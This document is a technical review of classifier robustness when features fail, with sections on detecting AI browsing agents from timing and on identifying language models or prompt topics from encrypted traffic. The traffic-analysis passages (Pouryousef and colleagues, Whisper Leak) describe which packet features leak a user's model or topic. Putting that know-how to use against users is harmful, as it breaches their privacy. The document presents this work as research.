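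Computing $v(T)$ requires values for the features not yet revealed, and there are two common ways to supply them. The interventional version takes them from other visitors chosen at random. For a weighted sum, $\phi_i$ is then $w_i$ times the feature's distance from its average. For a typical visit by the slow program, $\phi_i$ is 1.25 for each gap and 1 for click height. The browser gap's value would be 2.25 if the classifier did not include the server gap, so including the server gap lowers it substantially, as with shuffling.

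The conditional version, which takes the unknown values from visitors who resemble this one on the features already revealed, can mislead in another way. Suppose the site logs two identical copies of a feature and the classifier reads only copy 1. In half of the orders, copy 2 is revealed first and gets all the credit, because its value also reveals copy 1's. Each copy therefore ends up with half the credit, although the whole score depends on copy 1 and only a fault in that copy would corrupt it.

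SHAP values also describe the classifier's score, whether or not it is right, and computing them requires no labels. They can help find features worth testing, especially if the analyst adds up the signed values within each source before ranking, but they can't replace $B$.

### What retraining can hide

Choudhary and colleagues deleted the cursor-jump feature, retrained the classifier and reported that the score hardly changed. This method gives $A$ and $C$ but not $B$, the deployed classifier's score under the fault. $B$ can't be inferred from $C$. In the table above, $C$ is 96.4% for the browser gap whether $B$ is 60.1% or 95.8%.

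Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, give a good example of how much a retrained score can miss. They trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to spot attacks in summaries of network connections. They suspected that some features identified machines instead of attacks. One was time-to-live, a packet counter that depends on the sender's operating system and its distance in network hops. Different machines had generated the attacks and the normal traffic in the training data, so the classifier could use this counter to tell them apart. Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in three stages, retrained each time, and tested every version on the original network and on one from another institution.

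| Features removed so far | Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% |
| Packet lengths too | 32 | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% |
| TCP flags and window sizes too | 29 | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% |

The three classifiers had learned very different rules, as their results on the other network show, but F1 on the original network changed by only 0.0006 between the stages. Those F1 scores alone would make the removed features look unimportant. At the middle stage, removing more suspect features made the result on the other network worse. Atif and Ali suggest that packet lengths carried some information that was valid on both networks, but they didn't test this.

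The 0.81 is probably optimistic, since the 29 features were chosen by their score on that same second network. XGBoost trained on the second network and tested on the first had an F1 of only 0.07. It is also worth retraining more than once, because a random forest (another tree method) with the 29 features scored from 0.57 to 0.76 on the second network across four random seeds.

### TabFSBench

*TabFSBench*, the benchmark of missing features introduced earlier, measures $A$ and $B$ on a large scale. Cheng and colleagues used twelve datasets, eight for classification and four for predicting a quantity. They tested four kinds of model: tree-based models, deep neural networks, general language models and language models adapted to tables. They also used four removal schemes:

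- remove one feature at a time
- remove features in order, starting with those most correlated with the label
- remove them in order, starting with the least correlated
- remove a random set of a given size

In each case they filled the gaps with the training mean.

With 20% of the features removed at random, accuracy on the binary tasks fell by 6.5% for LightGBM, 3.5% for CatBoost and 0.9% for NODE, a neural network with a tree-like structure. These are relative changes, so a fall of 3.5% from 86.9% is about 3 percentage points. LightGBM and CatBoost, like XGBoost, build ensembles of decision trees by boosting, so even closely related methods can differ by about a factor of two in how much accuracy they lose.

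Cheng and colleagues' rankings only partly support their conclusion that models that do well on intact data also tend to do well when features are missing. The pattern holds only when few features are missing. On the binary tasks, the rank correlation between accuracy on intact data and accuracy with features removed is 0.60 when 20% of the features are removed, 0.14 at 40% and about zero at 60%. ModernNCA, which classifies an input by comparing it with similar training examples, fell from first place to 22nd.

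Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, give results for seven models under random removal. These are the binary tasks:

| Model | Intact accuracy | Loss, 20% removed | Loss, 40% removed | Loss, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.9% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| ModernNCA | 86.9% | 16.1 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.2% | 4.3 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
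| XGBoost | 84.2% | 7.6 | 21.8 | 26.1 |
| Random forest | 83.8% | 7.4 | 21.6 | 25.5 |
| RealMLP | 81.3% | 6.9 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| MLP | 80.5% | 2.4 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

This follow-up subtracts the losses as percentage points, whereas *TabFSBench* defines them as relative changes. The scores on damaged data are therefore uncertain by a few points, but the models rank in the same order either way. The plain neural network (MLP) is last on intact data but second, after CatBoost, once 40% of the features are missing. Friedjungová and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019, when their more accurate classifiers lost more accuracy after estimates replaced real features. A buyer who looks only at a model's score on intact data learns little about how it will cope with a large fault.

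The table also shows that, with 20% of the features gone, CatBoost still scores about 83% and ModernNCA about 71% to 73%. The remaining features evidently support at least CatBoost's score, so at least about 11 points of ModernNCA's loss were avoidable and came from how it handled the filled-in values. It may match rows containing several averages to the wrong neighbours.

Cheng and colleagues also report a linear relationship between the drop in performance and the importance of the removed features, measured as the sum of their correlations with the label. The sum has a correlation of 0.74 with the drop, so it is a useful rule of thumb but leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained. Part of the trend may reflect the number of features removed, since removing more of them increases both the sum and the drop.

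The rule fails completely for features that matter only in combination. Both features in the earlier product example and the page-loading time in the noise example each have zero correlation with the label, so the rule predicts no loss from removing any one of them.

Redundancy causes errors in the other direction. In the three-feature example, the browser gap has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and click height 0.71. The classifier loses 1.1 points when the browser gap is set to its midpoint and 2.6 when click height is, the reverse of the order the correlations suggest. Removing both gaps instead of one doubles the summed correlation but makes the loss eleven times as large. It is therefore reasonable to use the sum to decide which features to test first, but not to skip testing the rest.

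### Newer tabular models

TabPFN v2 is a tabular foundation model. Its developers trained it once on a huge number of synthetic tables, and it classifies new rows in a dataset by reading the labelled rows as context, without further training. Cheng and colleagues call it especially vulnerable to missing features, and it did lose more performance than CatBoost and the MLP. On the binary tasks, however, it lost less than XGBoost and the random forest at every level of missing features in the table.

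Models of this kind need no task-specific training, so the site can get the retrained baseline just by deleting the failed column from the context and the new row, then running the model again. Mean filling doesn't test this advantage. Once the site has noticed the fault and knows which feature failed, it can get $C$ instead of $B$ almost immediately.

Results from 2026 cover parts of the question. Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026), in *Data Language Models*, kept the training data complete and blanked random cells in the test data of 15 datasets. This is how the AUC changed:

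| Share of cells missing | XGBoost, mean fill | XGBoost, nearest-neighbour fill | TabPFN-2.5 | Schema-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| 20% | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| 50% | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.839 | 0.907 |
| 70% | 0.642 | 0.689 | 0.754 | 0.882 |

Schema-1 is their own company's model, and it takes the pattern of missing values as an input. The two XGBoost columns use the same classifier, so the 0.047 difference between them at 70% is loss that a better fill value avoided. However, blanking scattered cells does less damage than losing a whole source. If each cell goes missing independently, a row that lacks the browser gap will often still have the server gap, whereas a clock failure removes every clock-dependent feature from every row.

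*End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reused the one-feature-at-a-time scheme from *TabFSBench*. It compressed the context to between 1% and 16% of its original rows and found no significant difference in average rank from the uncompressed model. Average rank doesn't measure how much accuracy either version lost, since two models that both lose most of their accuracy can still rank equally.

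*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested changes of population instead of missing features. Every model lost performance, by 0.003 to 0.060, and the models' scores on familiar data were still related to their scores on unfamiliar data. That relationship may not hold when features fail, because in *TabFSBench* it disappears quickly as features go missing.

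### Choices that change the result

The fill value should be whatever the deployed pipeline will produce. If the tester can change the pipeline, an estimate from the other features is worth trying. Friedjungová and colleagues compared several ways to reconstruct whole missing features and found that linear regression and MICE, which estimates missing features from one another in repeated rounds, were generally the most reliable. More complex estimators sometimes did better but more often did worse. On a breast-cancer dataset, classifiers lost less than 1% of their accuracy when half the features were reconstructed. On MAGIC, a telescope dataset, they lost about 10%, presumably because its features predict one another less well.

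A tester also has to decide how many features to remove at once. Removing one at a time misses faults that affect several features together, and removing random sets usually misses them too. If three of a classifier's 41 features depend on one clock, removing 8 at random takes out all three only about once in 190 trials. Removing all the features that share a source takes fewer tests and is more realistic. With six sources, there are six tests of single sources and fifteen of pairs.

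Whether to report the average or the worst case depends on what causes the faults. If features fail by accident, a sensible average weights each feature by how often it fails. If someone may choose which feature to attack, the average is nearly irrelevant, and the tester should report the worst feature, with results broken down by class. The largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, so it is best to measure the worst feature again on fresh data.

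The metric can understate a serious loss. With 40% of the features removed, CatBoost's relative loss on the binary tasks is 10.5%, or about 9 percentage points of accuracy. If the two classes are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so CatBoost has lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

F1 can be even more misleading. Atif and Ali also tested a language model, RoBERTa, on the unfamiliar network, where half of the test connections were attacks. It flagged 78% of the normal connections as attacks, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of attacks and normal connections that it labelled correctly, was 55%. Yet its F1 was 0.66, which might pass for a moderate loss. A detector that flagged every connection would have had a slightly higher F1 of 0.67.

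## What happens when timing is the feature that fails

Timing is often one of a classifier's strongest features and one of its least stable, because the gap between two events includes everything that happens between them. When an AI agent browses a website, the gap between two clicks includes the time it takes the browser software to capture the page, the network to carry the image to the model, the model to choose an action and the page to respond. The model's share is a good clue to its identity, because models differ in size and in how much text they generate before acting. The rest depends on the network, the hardware and how busy the servers are, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

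Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier has 41 features, 15 of which are durations or statistics of the gaps between events, so a change in timing can affect all 15 at once.

Researchers who study encrypted traffic used to discount timing because it is noisy. In website fingerprinting, an observer tries to tell which site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted packets. The anonymity network Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, which makes packet size uninformative, so most of the leading classifiers used the order of incoming and outgoing packets. In *Tik-Tok*, Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues (2019) tested whether timing was worth adding. They trained separate neural networks on packet direction, on timestamps and on the two combined. For ordinary sites, timing added almost nothing, because direction alone already reached about 98% accuracy and the combination reached 98.4%. For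 onion sites, which are reachable only through Tor, timestamps alone did best at 66%, compared with 53% for direction and 64.7% for the combination. But each network was tested on the same kind of traffic it was trained on, so these results don't show what happens when the timing changes after training.

### From cable to Wi-Fi

Rau, Georgieva and colleagues (2026), in *From Ethernet to Wi-Fi*, changed the timing after training. They simulated eight kinds of network traffic, including calls, games, video streaming and bulk downloads, over an uncongested Ethernet cable and over Wi-Fi under various loads. They trained an XGBoost classifier on only the Ethernet data to label each five-second window of traffic from 29 features, such as packet sizes, packet counts and the gaps between packets. Its accuracy was 99.3% on new Ethernet traffic and 88.4% on a Wi-Fi scenario held back for the final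 test.

Nearly all of the 11-point loss comes from one class. The classifier made 281 errors in 2,430 windows. It misclassified all 270 bulk-download windows, but only 11 windows from the other seven classes combined.

Rau and colleagues traced a similar confusion in their Wi-Fi development scenarios partly to the time between the first and last packets in a five-second window. On Ethernet, a program that sends data continuously fills the whole window, while video arrives in bursts and spans less of it. On Wi-Fi, video also filled nearly the whole window, and the classifier labelled about half of the video windows as continuous transfers.

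They then looked for more robust features. They dropped some, including the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, and replaced some raw measurements with ratios, such as the shortest gap divided by the mean gap. A new classifier using the resulting seven features, again trained only on Ethernet, scored 98.3% on the development scenarios and 99.9% on the final one. Its accuracy on Ethernet was 99.5%, so a test on Ethernet alone would have shown almost no difference between the two sets of features.

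One of the new timing ratios still led the classifier to mistake continuous transfers for video. It measures the share of the window that remains after subtracting the longest pause. On Ethernet, it was at least 0.9996 for continuous transfers and at most 0.68 for video. On busy Wi-Fi, the transfers began to pause, and the classifier labelled almost all those with a value below 0.98 as video. The effective cut-off was evidently near the top of the gap between the two Ethernet ranges, so a small drop in the ratio was enough to change the label. In the development scenarios, the classifier recognised only 39% of continuous transfers, down from 93% with the original 29 features, even though its overall accuracy rose by ten points.

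A redundant feature can also become necessary when conditions change. On Ethernet, mean packet size correlated above 0.98 with another measure of packet size, so Rau and colleagues dropped it at one stage. They could not have seen from the Ethernet results that it was needed, but on Wi-Fi the resulting classifier mislabelled all 540 windows of one fast type of stream. Putting the feature back corrected them.

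Only part of the original loss is due to Wi-Fi, because the Wi-Fi scenarios also had different data rates and mixes of applications. Finding the seven features required labelled Wi-Fi data, although the classifier never trained on it.

### Delays between an agent's actions

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a similar change by adding random delays between the actions of their 14 AI models. Without delays, timing features had by far the largest SHAP values, led by the standard deviation of the gaps, the mean gap between clicks and the wait before the first action. The F1 of a classifier trained on normal sessions fell sharply as the delays grew. Retraining it on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss.

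A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one model averages 4 seconds between actions and another averages 6, and the classifier separates them at 5. Now add a random delay to each gap, uniformly distributed between 0 and 5 seconds. The delays average 2.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Over a session with 100 gaps, the variation mostly averages out, so the mean gap rises by 2.5 seconds, give or take about 0.14. The faster model now averages about 6.5 seconds, and the deployed classifier labels it as the slower one nearly every time. Moving the cut-off to 7.5 seconds separates the two almost as well as before.

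Other timing features do lose information. If the standard deviation of the gaps was 1 second for the first model and 2 for the second, the delays raise it to about 1.8 and 2.5, which shrinks the difference by nearly a third. A feature that depends on a single interval gets the full 1.44 seconds of noise, with no averaging to reduce it. It therefore makes sense for a retrained classifier to put more weight on features that don't involve time. Lugoloobi and colleagues saw this shift after retraining on sessions with 5-second delays. SHAP values fell for the timing features and rose for features such as click position and the share of key presses on keys like Enter and Tab.

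Retraining the classifier on all 14 models takes about three seconds. It takes more effort to notice that conditions have changed and then collect labelled sessions under the new ones.

#### Changing the software that runs the model

The delay experiment changes timing deliberately. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested an ordinary technical change that can affect it. They ran three AI models on two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, which are programs that run a model on a server and return its output. They trained classifiers on sessions from one engine and tested them on the other, then trained classifiers on sessions from both. They repeated this with timing features only and with content features only, such as action types, click positions and keys pressed. These are the macro-F1 scores, where guessing would give about 0.33:

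| Features | Tested on SGLang, trained on vLLM | Tested on SGLang, trained on both | Tested on vLLM, trained on SGLang | Tested on vLLM, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.843 | 0.936 | 0.829 | 0.968 |
| Timing only | 0.848 | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.934 |
| Content only | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.735 |

Timing features score higher than content features in every column, but their scores also drop much more when the engine changes. A classifier that wasn't trained on the test engine scores 9 to 13 points lower than one that was when it uses timing features, and less than 1 point lower when it uses content features. The classifier with all the features loses about as much as the one with timing alone, so including the stable features didn't prevent the drop.

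The bottom row also gives a rough baseline for losing timing altogether, a drop of about 23 points when the classifier is retrained on both engines without the timing features. In this test, much of the loss from a complete timing failure would therefore be unavoidable, unlike most of the loss from a delay. Three models are too few to tell whether that holds for all 14. The experiment also didn't vary the hardware, which could shift timing further.

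#### Changing the prompt or the harness

Changing the agents' instructions lowered the classifier's score more than changing the engine did. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four AI models shopping on Amazon a new prompt that prescribed a browsing procedure, such as looking at results in the order displayed. Such a prompt can change both what the agents do and when they do it. The classifier trained on the original prompt scored 0.917 on sessions with that prompt and 0.443 on sessions with the new one, where guessing would score about 0.25. A classifier retrained on the new prompt scored 0.955.

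The models were therefore no harder to tell apart under the new prompt, and may have been slightly easier. The prompt only changed how they differed, in ways the deployed classifier didn't detect. A classifier trained on an equal mix of the two prompts scored 0.889 on the original and 0.910 on the new one. These scores are 3 to 5 points below those of the classifiers specialised for each prompt, but performance doesn't collapse on either prompt.

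Changing the harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks, hurt the classifier even more. The main experiments used Midscene.js, which gives the model only screenshots. This test added Browser Use, which also provides the text of the page's code. With six AI models answering Wikipedia questions, a classifier trained on Midscene.js scored 0.812 on Midscene.js but 0.099 on Browser Use, below the 0.167 expected from guessing. This meets the definition of a sudden failure, but a classifier trained on Browser Use scored 0.795 there, and one trained on both scored 0.750 and 0.777 on the two harnesses. Since a new harness changes the available actions as well as their timing, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop was due to timing.

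The classifier can fail even when only the questions change. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested it on another, keeping the website, harness and 14 models the same. Macro-F1 was 41%, compared with 75% for a classifier trained on the second set. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, F1 fell from 97% to 2%. Training on both sets raised macro-F1 on the second set to 77%. These drops happened without a sensor or clock failing, so a test of a timing fault should also measure how much the score changes when only the task changes.

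### Removing features and training again

The other approach is to delete features and retrain, which measures redundancy. Choudhary and colleagues did this with a detector that distinguishes humans, simple bots and AI agents. They started with 17 behavioural features, then repeatedly removed the least useful one and retrained the detector. The macro-F1 was 0.987 with all 17 features, 0.996 with nine and 0.989 with five. It then fell to 0.978 with four, 0.904 with two and 0.755 with one. The detector still caught every AI agent with two features, but only 70% of them with one.

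This shows a lot of redundancy, but it's close to a best case because the procedure removes the least important feature at each step, whereas a fault can affect the most important one first. Choudhary and colleagues chose each removal by its effect on the test score, which makes the later scores somewhat optimistic. The small rises mean little, since 0.009 is about four sessions in a test set of 462. Seven yes/no features describing the browser also stayed in every version, so the "one-feature" detector had eight inputs.

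Four of the last five features remaining were times or rates: the rate of mouse events, the standard deviation of click durations, and the mean and standard deviation of typing speed. The first two lasted longest. The detector can therefore work without most of its features, but a broken clock would damage nearly all of the ones it relies on most. The features that Choudhary and colleagues designed to capture an agent's pauses during model processing were all gone within ten removals, and the detector still caught every agent. The useful timing information evidently comes from how the browser software generates individual events.

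The bots in this study are synthetic, with feature values drawn from normal distributions that Choudhary and colleagues chose to match earlier research. The human data comes from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did ordinary web tasks, all using the same model family and automation software. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the detection test after retraining without features tied to the type of task, such as typing speed, scrolling speed and the gaps between actions. Agent F1 was still 1.000, and the macro-F1 of the tree-based detector fell from 0.996 to 0.985. The difference in tasks therefore doesn't seem to explain the agent result, but the exact F1 scores depend on the synthetic bots.

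#### Timing in encrypted traffic

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) removed whole groups of features instead. They recorded encrypted traffic between users and ten language models, then trained random forests to identify the model from packet sizes, directions and times. For each group of features, they trained one classifier on that group alone and another on all the other features. The test prompts did not appear in the training data.

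| Feature group | Number of features | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 168 | 95.7% | – |
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

The 28 timing features alone identify the model two times in three, against one in ten for guessing, yet removing them from the full set doesn't lower accuracy. Their removal tests whether they add anything to the other 140 features, many of which depend on the same clock. The 75 burst features, which describe runs of packets in the same direction, include how long bursts last and how far apart they are. The rate features also divide by time. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier would still work if the clock failed.

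A separate analysis by Pouryousef and colleagues gives a better estimate of the accuracy that would remain. Using only the packets sent by the model, they found that the number of bytes in each burst, which can be measured without a clock, gives 86.9% accuracy. So a classifier retrained without timing should reach at least about 87%, a loss of no more than 9 points.

The byte counts work so well because some of them nearly identify the model on their own. The size of a model's smallest burst hardly varied between responses, and it took eight different values across the ten models. The typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across models, but with a lot of overlap. Timing adds little as long as the identifying byte counts stay the same. However, they probably reflect how each service formats its messages, so a small software update might change them, and a classifier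 would then need timing again.

Timing matters more when the task is harder. Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to identify the type of prompt, such as code generation, summarisation or mathematical reasoning. They trained a separate classifier for each of the ten language models, this time with 22 features of the response. Average accuracy was 67.4% with all the features and 55.4% with timing alone. Retraining without timing lowered accuracy to 60.1%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about a seventh of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, which is right 16.7% of the time. Removing packet sizes lowered accuracy slightly more, by 8.3 points. Timing seems to carry some information about the type of prompt that packet sizes lack.

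Removing the size features and keeping timing causes a larger loss of accuracy. In another experiment, Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten types of task a team of AI agents was working on. Balanced accuracy was about 85% with all the features. It fell to between 54% and 59% when they retrained without any features based on packet sizes or byte counts, which left mainly timing and the pattern of activity.

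All these classifiers were trained and tested under matching conditions, with the language models running on the same server, which probably makes timing look more reliable than it would be in real use. Pouryousef and colleagues also tested some classifiers under changed conditions, but none of those tests varied the server or the network. Rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of classifiers trained on the original wording from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness of the models' answers cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. They also trained classifiers on teams of agents run by a central planner and tested them on teams whose agents talk to each other directly, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 52.0%.

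### When adding timing helps, and when it hurts

Timing can be redundant for one service but not another, even when the task and the classifier are the same. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who sees only encrypted traffic can tell that a user is asking a language model about a particular topic. They sent each of 28 language models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes, packet times or both.

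They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a classifier can find most of the target questions without many false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put guessing at 50%. These are three contrasting results for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time:

| Language model | Sizes only | Times only | Both |
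|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| claude-3-haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| lambda-llama-3.1-8b | 97.8% | 68.3% | 76.3% |

Timing is redundant for mistral-large. The service sends each token (a word or piece of a word) in its own packet, so packet sizes alone reveal the length of every token.

For claude-3-haiku, sizes and times are about equally useful and complement each other. Training without timing lowers the score by 11.1 points. This service sends about six tokens at once, which hides their individual lengths and may explain why sizes are less useful here. Batching can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's version of gpt-4o-mini sends one token at a time, and adding timing to sizes still raised the score from 81.3% to 88.5%.

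In the third and strangest result, adding timing to sizes lowered the LSTM's score by 21.5 points. Extra information can't reduce the best possible score, because a classifier can ignore it, so the loss must come from how this network learned. Two other kinds of classifier trained on the same traffic lost less than 1 point. This LSTM does far better when retrained without timing than it does with every feature intact, so the simplest improvement would be to remove timing before it fails.

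Adding timing to sizes changed the LSTM's score by less than 1 point for 15 of the 28 language models. It raised the score by 2.6 to 11.1 points for ten and lowered it by 1.5 to 21.5 points for three. In all ten cases where timing clearly helped, the LSTM had scored below 83% with sizes alone. Where it had scored 97% or more, timing never added more than 0.1 points. So timing is most useful, and losing it does the most harm, when the other features are weak.

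McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each set of inputs, so they didn't test what happens when timing fails in a classifier trained on both. The LSTM for mistral-large might ignore bad timestamps because it never needed them, or it might have learned to use them anyway.

### Deployed and retrained scores side by side

Only some of these experiments tested a classifier that had not been retrained. The table uses several measures, so the scores are comparable only within each row.

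| What changed | Original score | Deployed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt for AI agents (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.917 | 0.443 | 0.955 |
| New harness for AI agents, Wikipedia (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.812 | 0.099 | 0.795 |
| Ethernet to Wi-Fi, 29 features (Rau and colleagues) | 99.3% | 88.4% | not tested |
| 17 features cut to five (Choudhary and colleagues) | 0.987 | not tested | 0.989 |
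| Timing group removed, identifying the model (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 95.7% | not tested | 95.7% |
| Timing group removed, identifying the prompt type (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 67.4% | not tested | 60.1% |
| Timing removed, claude-3-haiku (McDonald and Bar Or) | 91.2% | not tested | 80.1% |

The deployed classifiers lost between 11 and 71 points, while the retrained ones lost at most about 11. These losses aren't directly comparable, because the top three rows change many features at once and the others delete features. But in the two rows with all three scores, retraining removed nearly all of the loss. The information was still in the data, but the deployed classifier couldn't use it. The delay experiment suggests the same for timing alone.

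None of the studies that removed timing tested a classifier already in use, so the 95.7% score for identifying a language model without the timing group doesn't show how a classifier would score after a clock failure. A test of clock failure would also have to corrupt the burst and rate features that depend on the clock.

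## Why training makes a classifier lean on one feature

A deployed classifier can fail even when the data contains enough information to score well, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier did when the agents' prompt changed. One cause is that once one feature classifies the training examples correctly, ordinary training often leaves other useful features nearly unused.

### How the gradient shrinks

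Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on labelled examples. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 for the two classes and $s$ the score. The product $ys$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. A common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. Gradient descent lowers it by moving every weight in small steps, and each example moves the weight of feature $j$ in proportion to

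$$\frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{ys}}$$

The factor $1/(1+e^{ys})$ is the same for every feature and falls as the margin grows, from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Once the classifier gets an example right by a margin of 5, that example moves all the weights about 1/75 as much as it did at the start.

Suppose program A always has a (rescaled) mean gap of 2 and a click height of 0.5, and program B has −2 and −0.5. Either feature alone would separate them. If both weights start at zero, the gap's weight grows four times as fast as click height's. A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its value, so the gap contributes 16 times as much. When the margin reaches 5, the gap contributes 4.7 and click height 0.3. If the site had logged only click height, the same amount of training would have made its weight seven times as large.

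The small weight on click height does no harm if the gap is missing and the site fills in the midpoint, 0, because the sign of the score then depends only on click height. But a false gap reading just 0.125 on the wrong side of the midpoint outweighs click height and flips the label.

How much a linear classifier leans on one feature depends partly on how long it trains. Examples that the strong feature gets wrong keep producing large gradients, which continue to train the other weights. Without a penalty on the weights, long training approaches the weights that best fit the training data, though these may still be concentrated on one feature if it is much stronger than the others. Weak features end up with less influence when the strong one gets nearly every example right, when a penalty keeps the weights small, or when a neural network has to construct the weak feature from raw inputs.

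### Weight undertraining

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, recount a case from Dean Pomerleau's work on self-driving vehicles. Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer along a dirt road. The vehicle drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The network steered mostly by a ditch, which was always on the right in training but was on the left when the vehicle drove the other way. It could also faintly detect the edges of the road but had not learned to steer by them.

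Sutton and colleagues reproduced the problem with ten weak features and a label whose probability depended on their sum. They added a strong feature equal to $\alpha$ times that sum, plus a little noise. They used 1,000 examples to train a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, then removed the strong feature at test time. Removing it made no difference when $\alpha$ was small, but accuracy fell sharply when $\alpha$ was large, even though the ten weak features still contained all the information about the label.

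The arithmetic of an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, shows why. Let each weak feature have weight $w$ and the strong one weight $v$. Ignoring the noise, the score depends only on $w+\alpha v$, which has to equal some value $c$. The smallest penalty comes from $v=10\alpha w$, so

$$w=\frac{c}{1+10\alpha^2}$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, each weak feature keeps 91% of the weight it would have on its own. It keeps 9% at $\alpha=1$ and 0.1% at $\alpha=10$. Shrinking all ten weights equally wouldn't change the sign of the remaining score, but weights learned from 1,000 examples also contain sampling error. When the true weights are smaller than that error, the remaining score is mostly noise.

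Undertraining can also reduce accuracy when no feature has failed. Sutton and colleagues divided the features for two language tasks into two overlapping groups, trained a model on each group and combined the models. F1 rose from 85.45% to 86.61% for finding names in news text, and from 94.34% to 94.77% for finding noun phrases. The combined model is mathematically equivalent to a single model of the original kind with averaged weights, so ordinary training could have produced those weights but didn't.

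### L2, L1 and tree splitting

Suppose two features are exact copies and the classifier needs a total weight of $W$ on them. The L2 penalty is $W^2/2$ for an even split and $W^2$ if all the weight is on one copy, so L2 divides the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is $W$ for any split between the copies. If one copy has a slight advantage, such as a larger scale or less noise, training can then put all the weight on it, and the other copy contributes nothing when that one fails.

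L2 doesn't always spread weight. If one copy of a feature has values ten times as large as another's, perhaps because of its units, L2 gives it ten times the weight, so it contributes 100 times as much to the score. Rescaling the features first prevents this. L2 also concentrates weight on a feature that summarises many others, as in Sutton and colleagues' example, and L1 does so more severely. With $\alpha=0.3$ and the noise ignored, the ten weak features contribute 53% of the score under L2 and none under L1.

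When two features have independent errors, using both gives a lower loss than using either alone. Training with a light L1 penalty will usually keep both, but a heavy penalty may drop the weaker one.

At each split, a decision tree uses the feature that reduces the loss most. If two features are near-duplicates, the tree tends to use the slightly better one every time, and splitting on the other afterward reduces the loss little further. Boosting doesn't necessarily correct this. With logistic loss, each new tree is fitted to gradients that are small for examples earlier trees already classify confidently and correctly, so those examples have little influence on later trees.

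Random forests consider only a random selection of features at each split. With 41 features and six candidates per split, a near-duplicate of a feature will be used in about 47% of the splits that use either copy, assuming both are more useful than the other 39 features. This spreads the splits between the copies but doesn't guarantee robustness. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with missing features, random forests lost almost exactly as much accuracy as XGBoost.

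### Gradient starvation

Neural networks compute intermediate features from their raw inputs, so training can leave a network without a useful feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and analyses a class where one feature appears in every example and another in only some. The common feature shrinks the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

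In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed that a small change in the data can make a network rely on one feature. They trained a network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, adding an L2 penalty or randomly switching off units during training did not restore the curved boundary.

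They also proved a version of the effect for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features whose learning is coupled, with $s_1$ larger, and let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training. Then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2}<0$$

Making the strong feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weak one. The proof assumes an L2 penalty and describes the network at the end of training, so slow learning alone can't explain the effect in this setting.

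An experiment with handwritten digits measured the accuracy lost by relying on colour. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit could give at most 75% accuracy. Each digit's colour agreed with its label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% in the test data. A standard network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on grey images, the retrained baseline, scored 73.0%, so about 49 points of the loss were avoidable.

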